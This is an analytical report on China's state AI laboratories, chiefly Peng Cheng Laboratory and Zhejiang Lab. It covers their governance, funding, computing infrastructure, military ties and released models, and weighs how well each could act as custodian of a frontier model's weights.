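# China's State AI Laboratories as Custodians of Frontier AI

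## What China's state AI laboratories are and what custody of a model involves

China's state AI laboratories are research centres that the central or a local government founded, mainly funds and ultimately directs. Four are prominent. Peng Cheng Laboratory, in Shenzhen, trains large language models and works with the equipment maker Huawei to connect China's AI computing centres. Zhejiang Lab, in Hangzhou, builds scientific models, which predict, design or reason in a field such as chemistry or earth science. Shanghai AI Laboratory releases general-purpose models and tests models for dangerous abilities. Qiyuan Laboratory, in Beijing, works mainly on language models, and its director is a major general in the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

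A laboratory that trains a model is the first to hold its weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. A model's custodian is the body that holds the weights and decides who may use, copy, inspect or release them. If a government wanted to keep a very capable scientific AI under its own control, a state laboratory would be an obvious place to put it. How well that would work depends on who backs the laboratory, who gives it orders and who can inspect it.

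### Ranks and legal forms

Chinese laboratories have a rank and, separately, a legal form, so one laboratory can carry two labels.

National laboratories have the highest rank. Under Article 48 of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Scientific and Technological Progress* (China Daily, 2021), the state builds them in fields with an "overall bearing on national security" and on the economy, and undertakes to fund the system steadily. The central government founds them and has not published a full list. In *China's State Key Laboratory System*, Weinstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) counted 20, including seven called national research centres. They also found that the tier had grown slowly. The science ministry approved more than 15 new national laboratories in 2006, but only one of those existed by 2021.

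Some laboratories founded by the central government are managed locally. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission, a city body, manages three national laboratories and the local bases of two others under what it calls "entrusted management". It supports their running costs and helps their staff with residence permits, housing and school places.

State key laboratories, which recent official texts call national key laboratories, come next. Most were already research groups in universities, companies or the Chinese Academy of Sciences before they won the title. Weinstein and colleagues identified 469, of which government bodies ran 285 and enterprises ran 184. The education ministry oversaw more than half of the government-run laboratories. In 2019 it budgeted 2.5 billion yuan for key laboratories and related facilities, slightly more than the Academy and about twice as much as the science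 ministry. The government is now reorganising this tier. In August 2025 the science minister unveiled plaques for 15 such laboratories in Hong Kong, as Wang and Meng (2025) reported in *15 national key laboratories unveiled in Hong Kong*.

Most of these laboratories are small. The government-run laboratories for which Weinstein and colleagues could find staff numbers averaged 66 full-time employees. By contrast, Qiyuan's recruitment page gives a staff of 1,000 to 2,000, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Brain-Computer Interface Systems, Qiyuan Lab, and the PRC's AI Push*. A typical key laboratory might use a frontier model or contribute to one, but it is an unlikely candidate to train and guard one.

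A provincial laboratory's founder, main funder and supervisor is a provincial government, sometimes together with a city. Zhejiang Lab and Peng Cheng are both in this tier, though Peng Cheng's exact rank is disputed. The Guangdong and Shenzhen governments set up Peng Cheng in 2018, according to *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, a brief from MERICS, a German institute that studies China.

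The new-type R&D institution is a legal form that a laboratory of any rank might have. Article 56 of the progress law provides for these institutions to draw on several sources of investment, operate on market lines and hire flexibly. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *10 New-Type R&D Institutions Give Rise to a Beijing Model*, the city gives researchers at its ten institutions long-term support and more freedom over research directions and money, and evaluates them by milestones over long cycles. MERICS also puts Peng Cheng in this category. The form suits a laboratory that has to compete with companies for engineers. It may suit a custodian less well, because several investors may each expect a copy of what the laboratory makes.

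### From the Party's commission to the laboratory director

The National People's Congress's *中华人民共和国科学技术进步法* (2021), the law on scientific and technological progress, affirms the Communist Party's leadership of science in general terms in Article 2. In March 2023 the CCP Central Committee and State Council issued a reorganisation plan that created a Central Science and Technology Commission inside the Party to exercise this leadership. According to *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (2023), a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the commission's duties include choosing the country's strategic research tasks, arranging the national laboratories, and coordinating military and civilian science. The plan also abolished an older Party group whose only job was building national laboratories.

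The Commission reports directly to the Politburo and has authority over the Ministry of Science and Technology (Qian, 2023, *Governance Restructuring of China's Science and Technology System*). Its head is Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and a member of the Politburo Standing Committee; China Daily (2026) still gave him that title in January 2026. The ministry also serves as the Commission's office. *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (Cheung, 2025) calls this dual role a herculean challenge for the ministry, which lost its science parks to the industry ministry in the same reform but kept responsibility for building national laboratories.

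Little of the Commission's work is public. Goodrich (2024), in *Reading the Tea Leaves on China's New Central Science and Technology Commission*, reconstructed some of it from notices published by ministries and local governments. The Commission seems to meet about four times a year. Its office reviews new government-backed laboratories and approved one in Xinjiang for very deep oil extraction. Goodrich found almost no public mention of the Commission in connection with AI, but thought it was almost certainly active in the field. Cheung quotes a July 2024 interview in which the science minister, Yin Hejun, credited the new arrangements with speeding up work in several fields, including AI. Yin's remark is consistent with Goodrich's guess, but it is not evidence of any particular decision about a laboratory or model.

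Provinces have copied the arrangement. Cheung reports that by mid-2024 more than ten had their own science commissions, many of them headed jointly by the provincial Party secretary and the governor. For a provincial laboratory, the provincial Party and the science department of the province or city that funds it probably matter most from week to week.

Article 52 of the progress law gives the director of a publicly funded laboratory full responsibility. A science and technology committee advises, a staff congress supervises, outside experts take some part in management, and candidates for director are supposed to compete for the post. The Party's constitution also requires a Party organisation in any research institute with three or more full Party members, and in a large laboratory this is normally a committee with a secretary. The Jamestown Foundation found that job advertisements from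 Qiyuan and similar laboratories required or preferred Party membership for managers and personnel officers, which gives some idea of the Party's reach. It is hard to tell from outside how the director and the Party committee would divide a decision about a model, and there may be no division where the director is also the Party secretary.

### The 2017 plan, the whole-of-nation system and the budget

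The laboratories got their AI mission from the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. According to China Justice Observer's legal database entry, *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), the plan's goals were for China to keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, achieve a significant breakthrough in basic theory by 2025 and generally lead the world by 2030. Weinstein and colleagues note that the plan assigned state key laboratories, in companies as well as in government, to work at the cutting edge of AI research.

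The Carnegie Endowment (2025) credits the plan with mobilising ministries, research institutes, local governments and private firms. It adds that Chinese leaders at the time understood AI through particular applications, such as computer vision for surveillance, speech recognition and industrial automation, and could not yet foresee what generative models would do. So the laboratories that grew up under the plan had a mandate to catch up and to spread the technology, and probably nobody was designing them to guard a single powerful model. The ambition has since widened. Johnson (2025) writes that by August 2025 the State Council's "AI+" plan had tied targets linked to artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-level ability) to the country's benchmarks for modernisation.

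The method for reaching such goals is called the "new-style whole-of-nation system". The old version dates from the Cold War, when the Party concentrated people and materials from across a poor country on building nuclear bombs and the missiles to carry them. According to Chinese analysts whom Cheung cites, the new version differs in two ways. The state used to assign a task to a single institute, but project teams now come from many industries, partly through competition. Companies and markets are also expected to supply some of the resources. The Party's Central Committee adopted the idea for core technologies in 2019. In September 2022, a commission under Xi Jinping spelled out that the state would set the direction and the market would keep a "decisive role" in allocating resources, two aims that are not easy to reconcile.

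In AI, for example, the government picked Baidu, Huawei, Alibaba and three other companies in July 2023 to develop national standards for large language models, with Shanghai AI Laboratory in the lead. MERICS doubts that rival firms will share their resources as freely as the system requires. Some Chinese scientists want the state to go much further. Zhang Yunquan, a computing researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a delegate to the national political advisory body, complained in 2024 that too many competing models had scattered the country's computing power and delayed "sovereign-level foundation models". He wanted the state to form teams as it had for the nuclear bomb and the first satellite.

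If Beijing took that advice, it would need somewhere to keep the resulting model. The whole-of-nation system would complicate this, because if six companies and two laboratories built a model together, all eight would know a good deal about it and some might already hold a copy.

China's central government plans to spend 426.42 billion yuan ($62 billion) on science and technology in 2026, up 10 per cent, while its overall spending is set to rise 5.5 per cent (Wang, 2026, *Sci-tech spending to rise 10% this year*). The Ministry of Finance's budget report (2026) gives the same science and technology figure. It also includes a 16.3 per cent rise for basic research and promises "full backing" for national and key laboratories. The National People's Congress approved the report on 12 March, according to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026).

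This figure covers every field of science, with no separate amount for AI laboratories, and excludes spending by provinces and cities. The ministry puts national spending on science and technology at 5.4 trillion yuan for 2021 to 2025, or nearly 1.1 trillion a year, about two and a half times the central figure for 2026. Local governments evidently spend the larger share, some of it from central transfers, and a provincial laboratory's budget depends at least as much on the finances of its province or city as on the central science budget.

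### Six questions about custody

A laboratory can be a good custodian in one respect and a poor one in another, so this section divides custody into six questions.

1. Who pays? A funder can attach conditions and can threaten to stop. Under Article 53 of the progress law, the state uses its evaluations to decide whether to support a publicly funded institute, change it or close it.
2. Who commands? This means whoever can order the laboratory to run the model for some purpose, to switch it off, or to hand over a copy. In China the answer includes Party bodies above the director, and it may include the armed forces.
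3. Who controls the computers? Weights do nothing without machines to run them on. A laboratory that shares or rents its machines, for instance through a national computing network, has to trust whoever operates them.
4. Who decides on access and release? The options run from a model that only staff can use, through a service that answers vetted outsiders, to an open-weight model that anyone can download. Open release is irreversible, since no custodian can call the copies back, and after it most of the other questions lose their point.
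5. Who secures the weights? Even a very large model fits on a few storage drives. The custodian has to worry about foreign intelligence services and also about its own employees and partners.
6. Who outside can inspect and correct? An inspector needs some independence from the people who fund and command the laboratory, and enough power to make it change course. Article 52 does call for outside experts and public oversight. But the law's chapter on research institutions contains nothing about AI models or their weights, and the state that evaluates these laboratories is the same state that founded them.

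A scientific model that can only answer questions needs almost as much guarding as one that can also run experiments or act on other computers. A model that can identify which of a million candidate molecules is worth making could also identify the most poisonous one, and a person could then do the lab work to make it. The custodian can train the model to refuse such requests or put a filter in front of it, but a thief with the weights can run the model without the filter and retrain it until it stops refusing.

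Control over access to a model matters even when its answers are harmless. If a model is much better than human experts at finding battery materials or drug candidates, the first people allowed to use it gain an advantage over everyone else, and the custodian decides who they are. Users also reveal what they are working on to whoever keeps the logs. In China, such a model would have many users. Biology is the largest field among the state key laboratories that Weinstein and colleagues catalogued, and an overseer would struggle to tell ordinary biology queries from dangerous ones.

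### Military-civil fusion and the evidence for military ties

It is hardest to tell who is in command where the armed forces may be involved. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology, staff and facilities between civilian and military institutions. Cheung dates the strategy to the mid-2010s and describes three high-level bodies that now divide responsibility for it: one under the Central Military Commission for defence technology, a Party commission for dual-use matters, and the Central Science and Technology Commission for mainly civilian science. All three ultimately answer to Xi, who heads both the Party and the military. In 2023 Xi proposed a broader successor, which Cheung calls national strategic integration. Very little about it is public.

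Local governments have created their own programmes for military-civil fusion. CSET's *Tianjin Municipal Action Plan for Military-Civil Fusion Special Projects in Intelligent Technology* translates one city's AI plan, which officials drafted partly to carry out the national plan of 2017. Documents like this show that the state wants civilian laboratories to serve the military, but not whether a particular laboratory does. Evidence about particular laboratories comes in three grades.

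The strongest evidence of a laboratory's military ties is a contract, a procurement notice, or a statement by the laboratory or the armed forces that it did a specific job for the military. Some state key laboratories come close to this standard just because of where they are housed. Weinstein and colleagues mention one for fluorine and nitrogen chemistry inside a research institute of NORINCO, a state-owned arms maker.

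Shared staff or partners are weaker evidence. Liao Xiangke, the general who directs Qiyuan, also oversees the Tianhe supercomputers at the National University of Defense Technology, and in 2021 Qiyuan published a study of American laboratories with a centre of the Academy of Military Science. Having a general as director is about the strongest evidence of this kind, and it bears directly on who commands the laboratory, but it doesn't show what the laboratory has built or for whom.

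The weakest grade of evidence is inference from dual-use research, which has both civilian and military applications. The Jamestown Foundation's article relies on it in part. The article concludes that some of Qiyuan's work may be sensitive because Qiyuan has advertised for specialists in brain-computer interfaces, which link the nervous system to a machine, and most of its current employees do not name their employer on a professional networking site. That may be true, but nearly all advanced AI research has some military use, including research at foreign universities, and by this standard alone almost every AI laboratory in the world would count as a military one. The lack of a known military contract, however, is only weak evidence that none exists, because such contracts are among the records a government is least likely to publish.

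## Peng Cheng Laboratory: municipal money, Huawei computers and a cyber range

Peng Cheng Laboratory, in the Nanshan district of Shenzhen, does research on communication networks, network security and AI. It runs a series of large AI computers called the Peng Cheng Cloud Brain, which Huawei and the search company Baidu have used to train language models. It also has a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which teams practise attack and defence. In principle it is a good place to keep a frontier model because it already has the computers, engineers and security specialists, but there are doubts, mostly about who else has a claim on the laboratory.

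### A provincial laboratory that probably became a national one

Guangdong's Party secretary, Li Xi, and its governor, Ma Xingrui, launched the laboratory on 22 December 2017, as Xu, Wu and colleagues (2017) reported for the news site Southern Net. It was one of the province's first four provincial laboratories and specialised in "cyberspace science and technology". Ma said the province wanted these laboratories to serve as a "reserve team" for future national ones. MERICS's *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)*, a short profile from 2025, says the governments of Guangdong and Shenzhen founded the laboratory in 2018. *Downrange*, Cary's (2022) survey of Chinese cyber ranges for CSET, says it opened in 2019. The three dates probably mark the launch ceremony, the formal founding and the start of work.

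The main institution behind the laboratory was the Shenzhen campus of Harbin Institute of Technology. Harbin is one of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", universities with long-standing ties to the arms industry. Guangzhou Daily (广州日报, 2017) listed the other co-founders, including Tsinghua and Peking universities, Shenzhen's national supercomputing centre, Huawei, ZTE, Tencent and the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, a state-owned rocket and missile maker. By 2022 the laboratory had 21 universities, 13 research organisations and 25 companies as partners, by Cary's count. These partners give it access to experts on almost any subject, but it would have to decide which of them could see a model, and some would have contributed people or equipment to it.

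The director is Gao Wen, a computer scientist known for his work on video compression. He already held the post in 2019, and MERICS still names him as director in its 2025 profile.

Peng Cheng may now be a national laboratory, but this is hard to confirm because Beijing has not published the full list. MERICS treats it as part of the national laboratory system, which is compatible with its legal form as a new-type R&D institution. The US government lists "Shenzhen Provincial Laboratory of Cyberspace Science and Technology" as one of Peng Cheng's aliases. The two are probably one body with two names, although Cary writes that the provincial laboratory leads Peng Cheng, which implies they are separate.

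The evidence for a promotion is indirect but fairly good. In a recruitment notice written before 2023, the laboratory (鹏城实验室) describes itself as a research institution that the central authorities approved and an important part of China's "national strategic science and technology forces". Provincial officials wrote in Guangdong's science and technology plan for 2021 to 2025 that the province had established two national laboratories by 2020, after having none. In its 2026 budget, Shenzhen's science and technology innovation bureau (深圳市科技创新局) lists goals for the year that include building a national laboratory to a high standard and getting more original results in fields such as 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. The bureau mentions the city's provincial laboratories separately.

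Peng Cheng is the obvious candidate because its main field is networks and the group hiring in the recruitment notice works on 6G. So it probably started as a provincial laboratory and became a national one by the end of 2020, though some records kept its old name.

Whether Peng Cheng is a national laboratory affects who could give orders about a model. If it is, an instruction from the Central Science and Technology Commission would override anything the Shenzhen government wanted. Shenzhen would still matter, because it evidently supplies much of the laboratory's money.

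### How much money the laboratory gets

Shenzhen's science bureau plans to spend 10.01 billion yuan in 2026, 12 per cent more than it budgeted at the start of 2025. Slightly over half, 5.31 billion yuan (about $770 million), is for "laboratories and related facilities". The bureau intends this money for basic research institutes, for national, provincial and city key laboratories, and for centres that test whether an invention works outside the laboratory. Its targets for the fund also include a quantum science centre and a scheme for sharing large scientific instruments. Peng Cheng's share must therefore be smaller than that total, perhaps much smaller.

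That gives a ceiling for one funding stream, and there are at least three others. The Shenzhen finance bureau's draft city budget for 2026, *深圳市 2026 年本级政府预算（草案）*, puts spending on science and technology at 37.03 billion yuan. The science bureau handles about 27 per cent of this, and some of the rest could reach Peng Cheng through other departments.

The city's development and reform department distributes construction money separately, and the draft budget sets aside 50 billion yuan for building work by government bodies in all fields. Construction could be a large expense for Peng Cheng. According to its recruitment notice, the laboratory had 145,000 square metres of offices and had begun work on a new campus of about 136 hectares, with the first part due in 2023.

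The central government is the third possible source. In the provincial plan, Guangdong promised that it and its cities would put more "matching" funds into national laboratories, which implies that they were adding to money from Beijing. The amount is not public.

The science bureau states in its budget that classified projects do not appear there. This probably refers to three funds whose performance targets were not published. The bureau set targets for 23 projects and printed them for 20. Subtracting those 20 from the full list of spending leaves two funds for recruiting talented people and one for grants from higher levels of government, together worth 816 million yuan. The budget includes the amounts for all three, and the published project lines add up exactly to the published total. The note is therefore not evidence of a secret Peng Cheng project, though one could still sit inside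 one of the broad funds or outside the bureau's budget altogether.

labindex's *PCL*, an anonymous online directory entry, gives a much larger figure for the laboratory's annual budget, 10 to 12 billion yuan. This figure has no known first-hand source. It is about twice the science bureau's laboratory fund and at least as much as the bureau's entire budget. Even if Peng Cheng received the whole fund, it would need another 4.7 to 6.7 billion yuan a year from other sources. A national laboratory that is building a campus and a supercomputer could conceivably receive that much, so the estimate could be right in some years. For now it is a rumour, and too unreliable for comparing Peng Cheng with other laboratories.

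The recruitment terms are better documented and suggest that the laboratory is not short of money. The Jamestown Foundation found Peng Cheng offering scholars in its top category 3 million yuan ($410,000) in research funding and a one-time bonus of 1 million yuan for moving back to China. In February 2025 the laboratory was advertising 129 posts in fields including software engineering, robotics, AI and information security. Chinese laboratories of this kind often require recruits to stay in the country for at least three years.

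According to its notice, the laboratory also has more than 1,500 flats for staff, helps with school places, runs joint doctoral programmes with 12 universities, and can decide for itself which recruits qualify for various government talent schemes. It had 31 academicians (members of China's national academies) at the time of the notice, but it appoints people both full-time and jointly with other institutions, so some of them presumably spend most of their week elsewhere. Joint appointments are normal in science, but they are a nuisance for a custodian because a person with two employers has loyalties to both and often uses both employers' computers.

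### What exists of the Cloud Brain

Published figures for the Cloud Brain mix existing machines with ones the laboratory hoped to build. The first platform had 100 petaflop/s of computing power, according to SHINE's *Huawei, PCL build Cloud Brain II, a new era in AI*, a 2019 promotional article. Huawei and the laboratory had just released the first phase of Cloud Brain II, which they expected to reach 1,000 petaflop/s in 2020.

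Cloud Brain II is an Atlas 900, a Huawei cluster of thousands of the company's Ascend 910 processors. Huawei rated the Atlas 900 at 256 to 1,024 petaflop/s at half precision, which uses 16-bit numbers and is precise enough for AI training. Traditional scientific simulations, such as weather models, mostly need 64-bit numbers, so the rating doesn't show how quickly the machine could run them.

The laboratory did build Cloud Brain II. Cary describes it as a working machine in 2022, with about half the speed of Fugaku, the Japanese computer that had led the world rankings. The comparison makes sense only at low precision, where Fugaku had reached about 2,000 petaflop/s. On the usual 64-bit test, Fugaku scored 442 petaflop/s.

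Cloud Brain III is much less certain. According to Caixin's *State-Backed Lab Picks Huawei Chip to Power Mega AI Computer in China* (2023), Gao Wen told a forum at Peking University in November 2023 that it would use Huawei's new Ascend 910C processor and have up to 16,000 petaflop/s. The laboratory expected it to be "probably" the largest AI computing platform in the world. According to labindex, the laboratory started to scale up the machine in early 2026. If so, it was far from complete two years after Gao's speech, but the date comes from the same entry as the unsourced budget figure. It is reasonable to count on 1,000 petaflop/s and to treat the other 16,000 as planned capacity, an unknown part of which exists. Even the full amount would no longer be a record, because American companies had built larger clusters by the end of 2024.

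Peng Cheng has an advantage here over a laboratory that rents its machines, because it could train and run a model on computers in its own buildings. But the laboratory also lends the Cloud Brain to companies, and the machine is connected to China Computing Net, the national network for sharing AI computers. MERICS reports that the laboratory now uses it to deploy Chinese models, such as DeepSeek's R1, on Chinese chips. Huawei designed the processors and the cluster, and only Huawei can fully repair or update them. Whoever maintains a computer can often reach what is stored on it. If Peng Cheng were the custodian of a secret model, Huawei's engineers would need either close supervision or the same clearance as the laboratory's staff.

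### Models trained at Peng Cheng

The laboratory is better known for helping others train models than for its own models. Cary calls the computing power it provided for PanGu, Huawei's family of large language models, the laboratory's most famous contribution to public research in China. The largest version of PanGu-α, which appeared in 2021, had 200 billion parameters, or weights, slightly more than the 175 billion of GPT-3, which OpenAI had presented the year before. The partners published the weights of two smaller versions, with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters, but withheld those of the largest. Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan followed in December 2021 with 260 billion parameters. Baidu trained it partly on the laboratory's Ascend processors and partly on its own Nvidia chips.

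PengCheng Mind is the laboratory's own general-purpose language model, dating from 2023. The full version has about 200 billion parameters. The laboratory has published a version with 7 billion, which outsiders can run without permission.

None of these models is close to the frontier at the end of 2026, and companies make China's leading models. Peng Cheng would be an odd choice if the government wanted a state laboratory to build the country's best model alone. It would be a more plausible place for a company to train a model under state supervision, because it has done something like this at least twice.

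Joint training can leave two organisations holding the same weights, a problem that a purely internal project would not have. During a run, the machines hold the weights and save full copies at intervals in case something fails. When Huawei or Baidu trains on the Cloud Brain, the laboratory therefore has a copy on its own storage for weeks or months, and the company normally takes one away at the end. Their contract determines who may keep what afterwards. A government that wanted a single custodian would have to settle this before the run started and later check that the other party had deleted its copies.

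Peng Cheng also does some work on AI for science. In April 2022 its Shennong platform set up a joint laboratory for AI-assisted drug design with a medical centre belonging to another Shenzhen institution (Shenzhen Bay Laboratory, 2022). The two sides planned to work together for five years. Drug design is one of the fields in which a much stronger model would need guarding, and staff at both institutions would have reason to use such a model in this project.

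### The cyber range and the military

Most cyber ranges consist of virtual machines, or computers simulated in software, that an operator can connect to resemble a real network. Users can try out an attack, or learn to stop one, without harming anyone. Peng Cheng has ranges for industrial control systems, smart cars, AI and general security work, according to Cary. The lab issued contracts for the AI range within months of opening, and Qi An Xin, a Chinese security company, won a contract to build it. Many uses of ranges are civilian. Cary thinks the work on industrial control systems is mainly about protecting connected factory equipment, and universities and companies worldwide train security staff on ranges.

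MERICS says the range was created by Fang Binxing, whom it calls the founding father of the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system. Fang has argued that China should use AI to make its cyberattacks more adaptable, secret and effective. MERICS thinks this makes it more credible that the laboratory's cyber work is not purely defensive. Fang's argument is only weak evidence for that, because it shows what he wants rather than what happens on the range.

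The case that the PLA uses the laboratory rests mainly on its partners. Cary found that the listed partners include the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, a defence laboratory and several state-owned arms companies. Another partner is Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which Cary connects with state-sponsored hacking campaigns. In 2017 the university agreed to help the PLA's cyber and space branch develop "new combat forces". One of its professors, Li Jianhua, is involved in Peng Cheng's range and runs a PLA-affiliated laboratory that studies AI for cyber attack and defence. In 2018 Li published a plan for developing cyber ranges, which stressed the ability to copy a network quickly. Cary points out that this ability would also help people plan an attack.

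Cary concludes from this that the PLA "may" use the range to practise offensive operations. Elsewhere in the same survey he goes further and writes that state hacking teams will "likely" use the laboratory. Three years later, MERICS wrote in its profile that the range "is believed to be used" by the PLA to practise offensive operations, but did not say who believes this. MERICS may have had other information, or Cary's inference may have been stated with more certainty as it passed from one publication to the next.

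Neither of them cites a contract between the laboratory and the PLA, a military procurement notice, or a statement from either side about an exercise on the range. The evidence is therefore of the middle grade, shared people and partners. It is strong for that grade because a military university is a formal partner and a researcher with a PLA-affiliated laboratory works on the range. It would be unsurprising if PLA teams had trained there, but nobody has publicly shown that they have.

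The rest of MERICS's case is weaker because it is inferred from dual-use research. About 410 of the laboratory's scientists work in fields that the authorities designate as frontier or strategic, and MERICS considers these likely to help military-civil fusion directly. Its examples are research on generating media, which could serve information operations, and research on networks for aerospace and unmanned vehicles. Gao is also trying to reinvent the "City Brain", an AI system for managing a city. MERICS traces the concept to the US Air Force, which developed it for decisions in combat, and warns that smart cities in China serve mass surveillance.

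Security specialists would be valuable to a custodian because they could attack the laboratory's own storage before a foreign intelligence service did, and use the range to test how well a new model hacks. But if the range also trains military hackers, a model that hacks well would be tested where the people with the most use for it train. Under the laboratory's present arrangements, only a decision by the director or somebody above him would keep the model from them.

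### The US Entity List

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) added Peng Cheng to the US Entity List on 6 January 2025, the day it was published in the Federal Register. Anyone sending the laboratory goods, software or technology covered by US export rules now needs a licence, and officials review applications with a presumption of denial. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and in some cases the Treasury, decides who is on the list. It can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

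The bureau gave one set of reasons for Peng Cheng and six other Chinese bodies. It accused them of obtaining, or trying to obtain, American products to help China modernise its armed forces. It also wrote that they had "demonstrable ties to activities of concern", and gave as examples work on hypersonic weapons, simulations of flight at hypersonic speeds, weapon designs and the harm they would do worked out with proprietary programs, and other help for military-civil fusion. The rule doesn't attribute any of these activities to Peng Cheng individually. Four of the other six bodies have optics or optoelectronics in their names. Another is Ji Hua Laboratory in Foshan, which Guangdong launched on the same day as Peng Cheng in 2017.

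The bureau was more specific elsewhere in the same rule, writing, for example, that Chengdu RML Technology had supplied the PLA with precision-guided missiles. It gave no comparable detail about Peng Cheng, perhaps because its evidence was thinner or secret. The legal test is also fairly low, since the committee needs only "reasonable cause to believe", from specific facts, that a body is involved in activities against US interests or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The listing therefore shows that several US departments judged that this test was met. It does not show that Peng Cheng worked on hypersonic weapons, and the bureau did not mention the cyber range. The Chinese government routinely condemns such listings as an abuse of export controls.

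The listing probably had little practical effect on the Cloud Brain, because the laboratory had chosen Huawei processors more than five years earlier. It put the laboratory's foreign collaborations at greater risk. MERICS counted 556 AI papers that researchers affiliated with Peng Cheng wrote with colleagues in Europe between 2017 and 2022, and it uses the laboratory to illustrate the pitfalls of such work. The listing also makes outside inspection harder. If Peng Cheng ever held a dangerous model and China agreed to let foreign specialists examine it, an American team would need a licence to hand over any unpublished testing software covered by the export rules, and officials would review the application with a presumption of denial.

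## Zhejiang Lab: a provincial laboratory that releases scientific models

Zhejiang Lab, in Hangzhou, builds AI models for geology, astronomy and genetics, and publishes several of them. It also leads a project to put AI computers on satellites. Peng Cheng is mainly a place where companies train general-purpose models, so Zhejiang Lab comes closer to being a government body with a powerful scientific model of its own. But it has so far tended to give its models away, and the committee that oversees its best-known one can probably only advise.

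### The province, the director and Alibaba

The Zhejiang provincial government, Zhejiang University and the internet company Alibaba founded the laboratory and unveiled it on 6 September 2017, according to China Daily (2018). A year later, under director Zhu Shiqiang, it opened five research centres, for robots, machine learning, chips, health data and internet search. None was for geology or astronomy, so the laboratory probably turned to these fields later.

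The province now seems to be the laboratory's most important founder. Zhejiang Online's *双星发射！三体计算星座加速组网* (2026) describes the laboratory as a non-profit new-type R&D institution that Zhejiang is building with the resources of the whole province. Zhong Lun, a law firm that advised the laboratory on releasing a model, names only the provincial government as the laboratory's funder.

The director is Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud computing business and is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. By law he has full responsibility for the laboratory, and foreign geologists who work with it describe him as the head of its management without mentioning a Party secretary. That omission is weak evidence about who would win a disagreement between Wang and the Party committee, because the committee has little reason to deal with them. The division of power between the director, the committee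 and the province is as unclear here as at other state laboratories.

Alibaba still has influence through its people. Ye Jieping is the technical lead of the laboratory's geology model. When he helped write *GeoGPT: Open science in practice*, an article for the magazine Geoscientist, he was a vice-president of Alibaba Cloud and only a visiting scholar at the laboratory. Alibaba has the clearest ties to the laboratory of any company, though the Jamestown Foundation also mentions a possible connection with DeepSeek, a developer in the same city. A visiting executive is harmless while the laboratory is publishing a model's weights anyway, but if it had to keep a model secret, it would need to decide whether a company employee could lead the work.

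### Money and staff

The only known total for the laboratory's funding comes from a critic, the Human Rights Foundation in New York. The advocacy group reports "at least $1.25 billion" from the provincial government in *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025), but its announcement doesn't give the years or the original source. If the sum covers the whole period since 2017, it comes to about $150 million a year. That is plausible for a large laboratory, and about a fifth of what Shenzhen budgets each year for all its laboratories and related facilities. There is no known official budget to check it against.

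There is no known official headcount for the whole laboratory either. In a March presentation, Zhejiang Lab (2026) reported about 220 full-time employees at its Computational Earth and Space Science Center. That makes the centre more than three times as large as the average government-run key laboratory in the count by Weinstein and colleagues.

The laboratory recruits abroad as well as in China. The Jamestown Foundation found that it offered overseas recruits furnished housing, more than 100,000 yuan ($14,000) to resettle, and a yearly return flight to visit relatives. Salaries advertised in 2024 reached 1.5 million yuan ($207,000). The laboratory announced a recruitment event for overseas candidates on 6 February 2024, and Peng Cheng announced one the next day in similar words. The foundation suspects a central body was coordinating them.

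### GeoGPT

Zhejiang Lab's best-known model is GeoGPT, a question-answering system for geologists. It runs on language models from several developers, which the laboratory trained further on geology. In 2024 users could choose among Alibaba's Qwen, the American company Meta's Llama and a model from the French company Mistral. By July 2026 the team had also trained versions on a DeepSeek model and on the laboratory's own 021 Science Foundation Model, according to Xinhua Silk Road's *A "Smart Key" Helps Unravel the Mysteries of Earth* (2026).

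The extra training material included open-access papers, Wikipedia and the abstracts of papers behind paywalls. In one part of the process, Huang, Wu and colleagues (*GeoGPT-RAG Technical Report*, 2025) used a language model to write questions and answers from the abstracts of a million public papers. They also added examples in which the supplied text did not contain the answer, to train GeoGPT to respond that it could not find one.

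GeoGPT uses retrieval-augmented generation. When a user asks a question, the software first searches a library of geology papers for relevant passages. It then gives those passages to the language model, which writes an answer from them and can cite the papers it used. The laboratory has published two of the search components. GeoEmbedding converts text into lists of numbers so that the software can find passages with a similar meaning, and GeoReranker then sorts the passages by how well they fit the question.

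To test the system, the team had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 1,000 questions from papers in GeoGPT's own library, and threw out 62 bad ones. GeoGPT's answers contained 53 per cent of the reference answers' statements without the search step and 67 per cent with it. In a separate test, experts judged about 86 per cent of its answers to 70 questions about petroleum exploration to be accurate.

These results are decent evidence that the search step helps, but much weaker evidence of how good GeoGPT is at geology. GPT-4o wrote the main set of questions from papers that the software could then search, and it also marked the answers. The tests of finished answers compared GeoGPT only with other versions of itself. *Open at the interface, closed at the core* (Cleverley, Errami and colleagues, 2026) notes that a general-purpose model with suitable instructions can outperform a specialised one. At the end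 of 2026, the leading general-purpose models very likely beat GeoGPT on many geological questions, at least when they can search the same papers.

The laboratory opened GeoGPT to users worldwide in April 2025 and has published the model weights and a list of training sources. Xinhua Silk Road reports that 55,000 researchers in 145 countries and regions had used it by July 2026. A team led by James Ogg of Purdue University used GeoGPT to extract structured data from nearly 30,000 pages of a standard reference work on fossil invertebrates.

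Geologists can download GeoGPT's weights but cannot rebuild the whole system from them, because parts of it are not open. Its developers call the laboratory's data-cleaning software proprietary, and some code belongs to other companies. Cleverley and colleagues conclude that the core software is closed and that outsiders therefore cannot check how the online service handles a question.

### Models for astronomy, general science and the genome

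OneAstronomy, from the same centre as GeoGPT, is meant to be a single model that learns from text and from the other data astronomers use. These include images, spectra (how much light an object gives off at each wavelength) and light curves (how its brightness changes over time). The centre's presentation also lists gravitational waves. The centre argues that astronomy suits this approach because observatories produce huge amounts of data of a few related kinds, with rare discoveries hidden in it.

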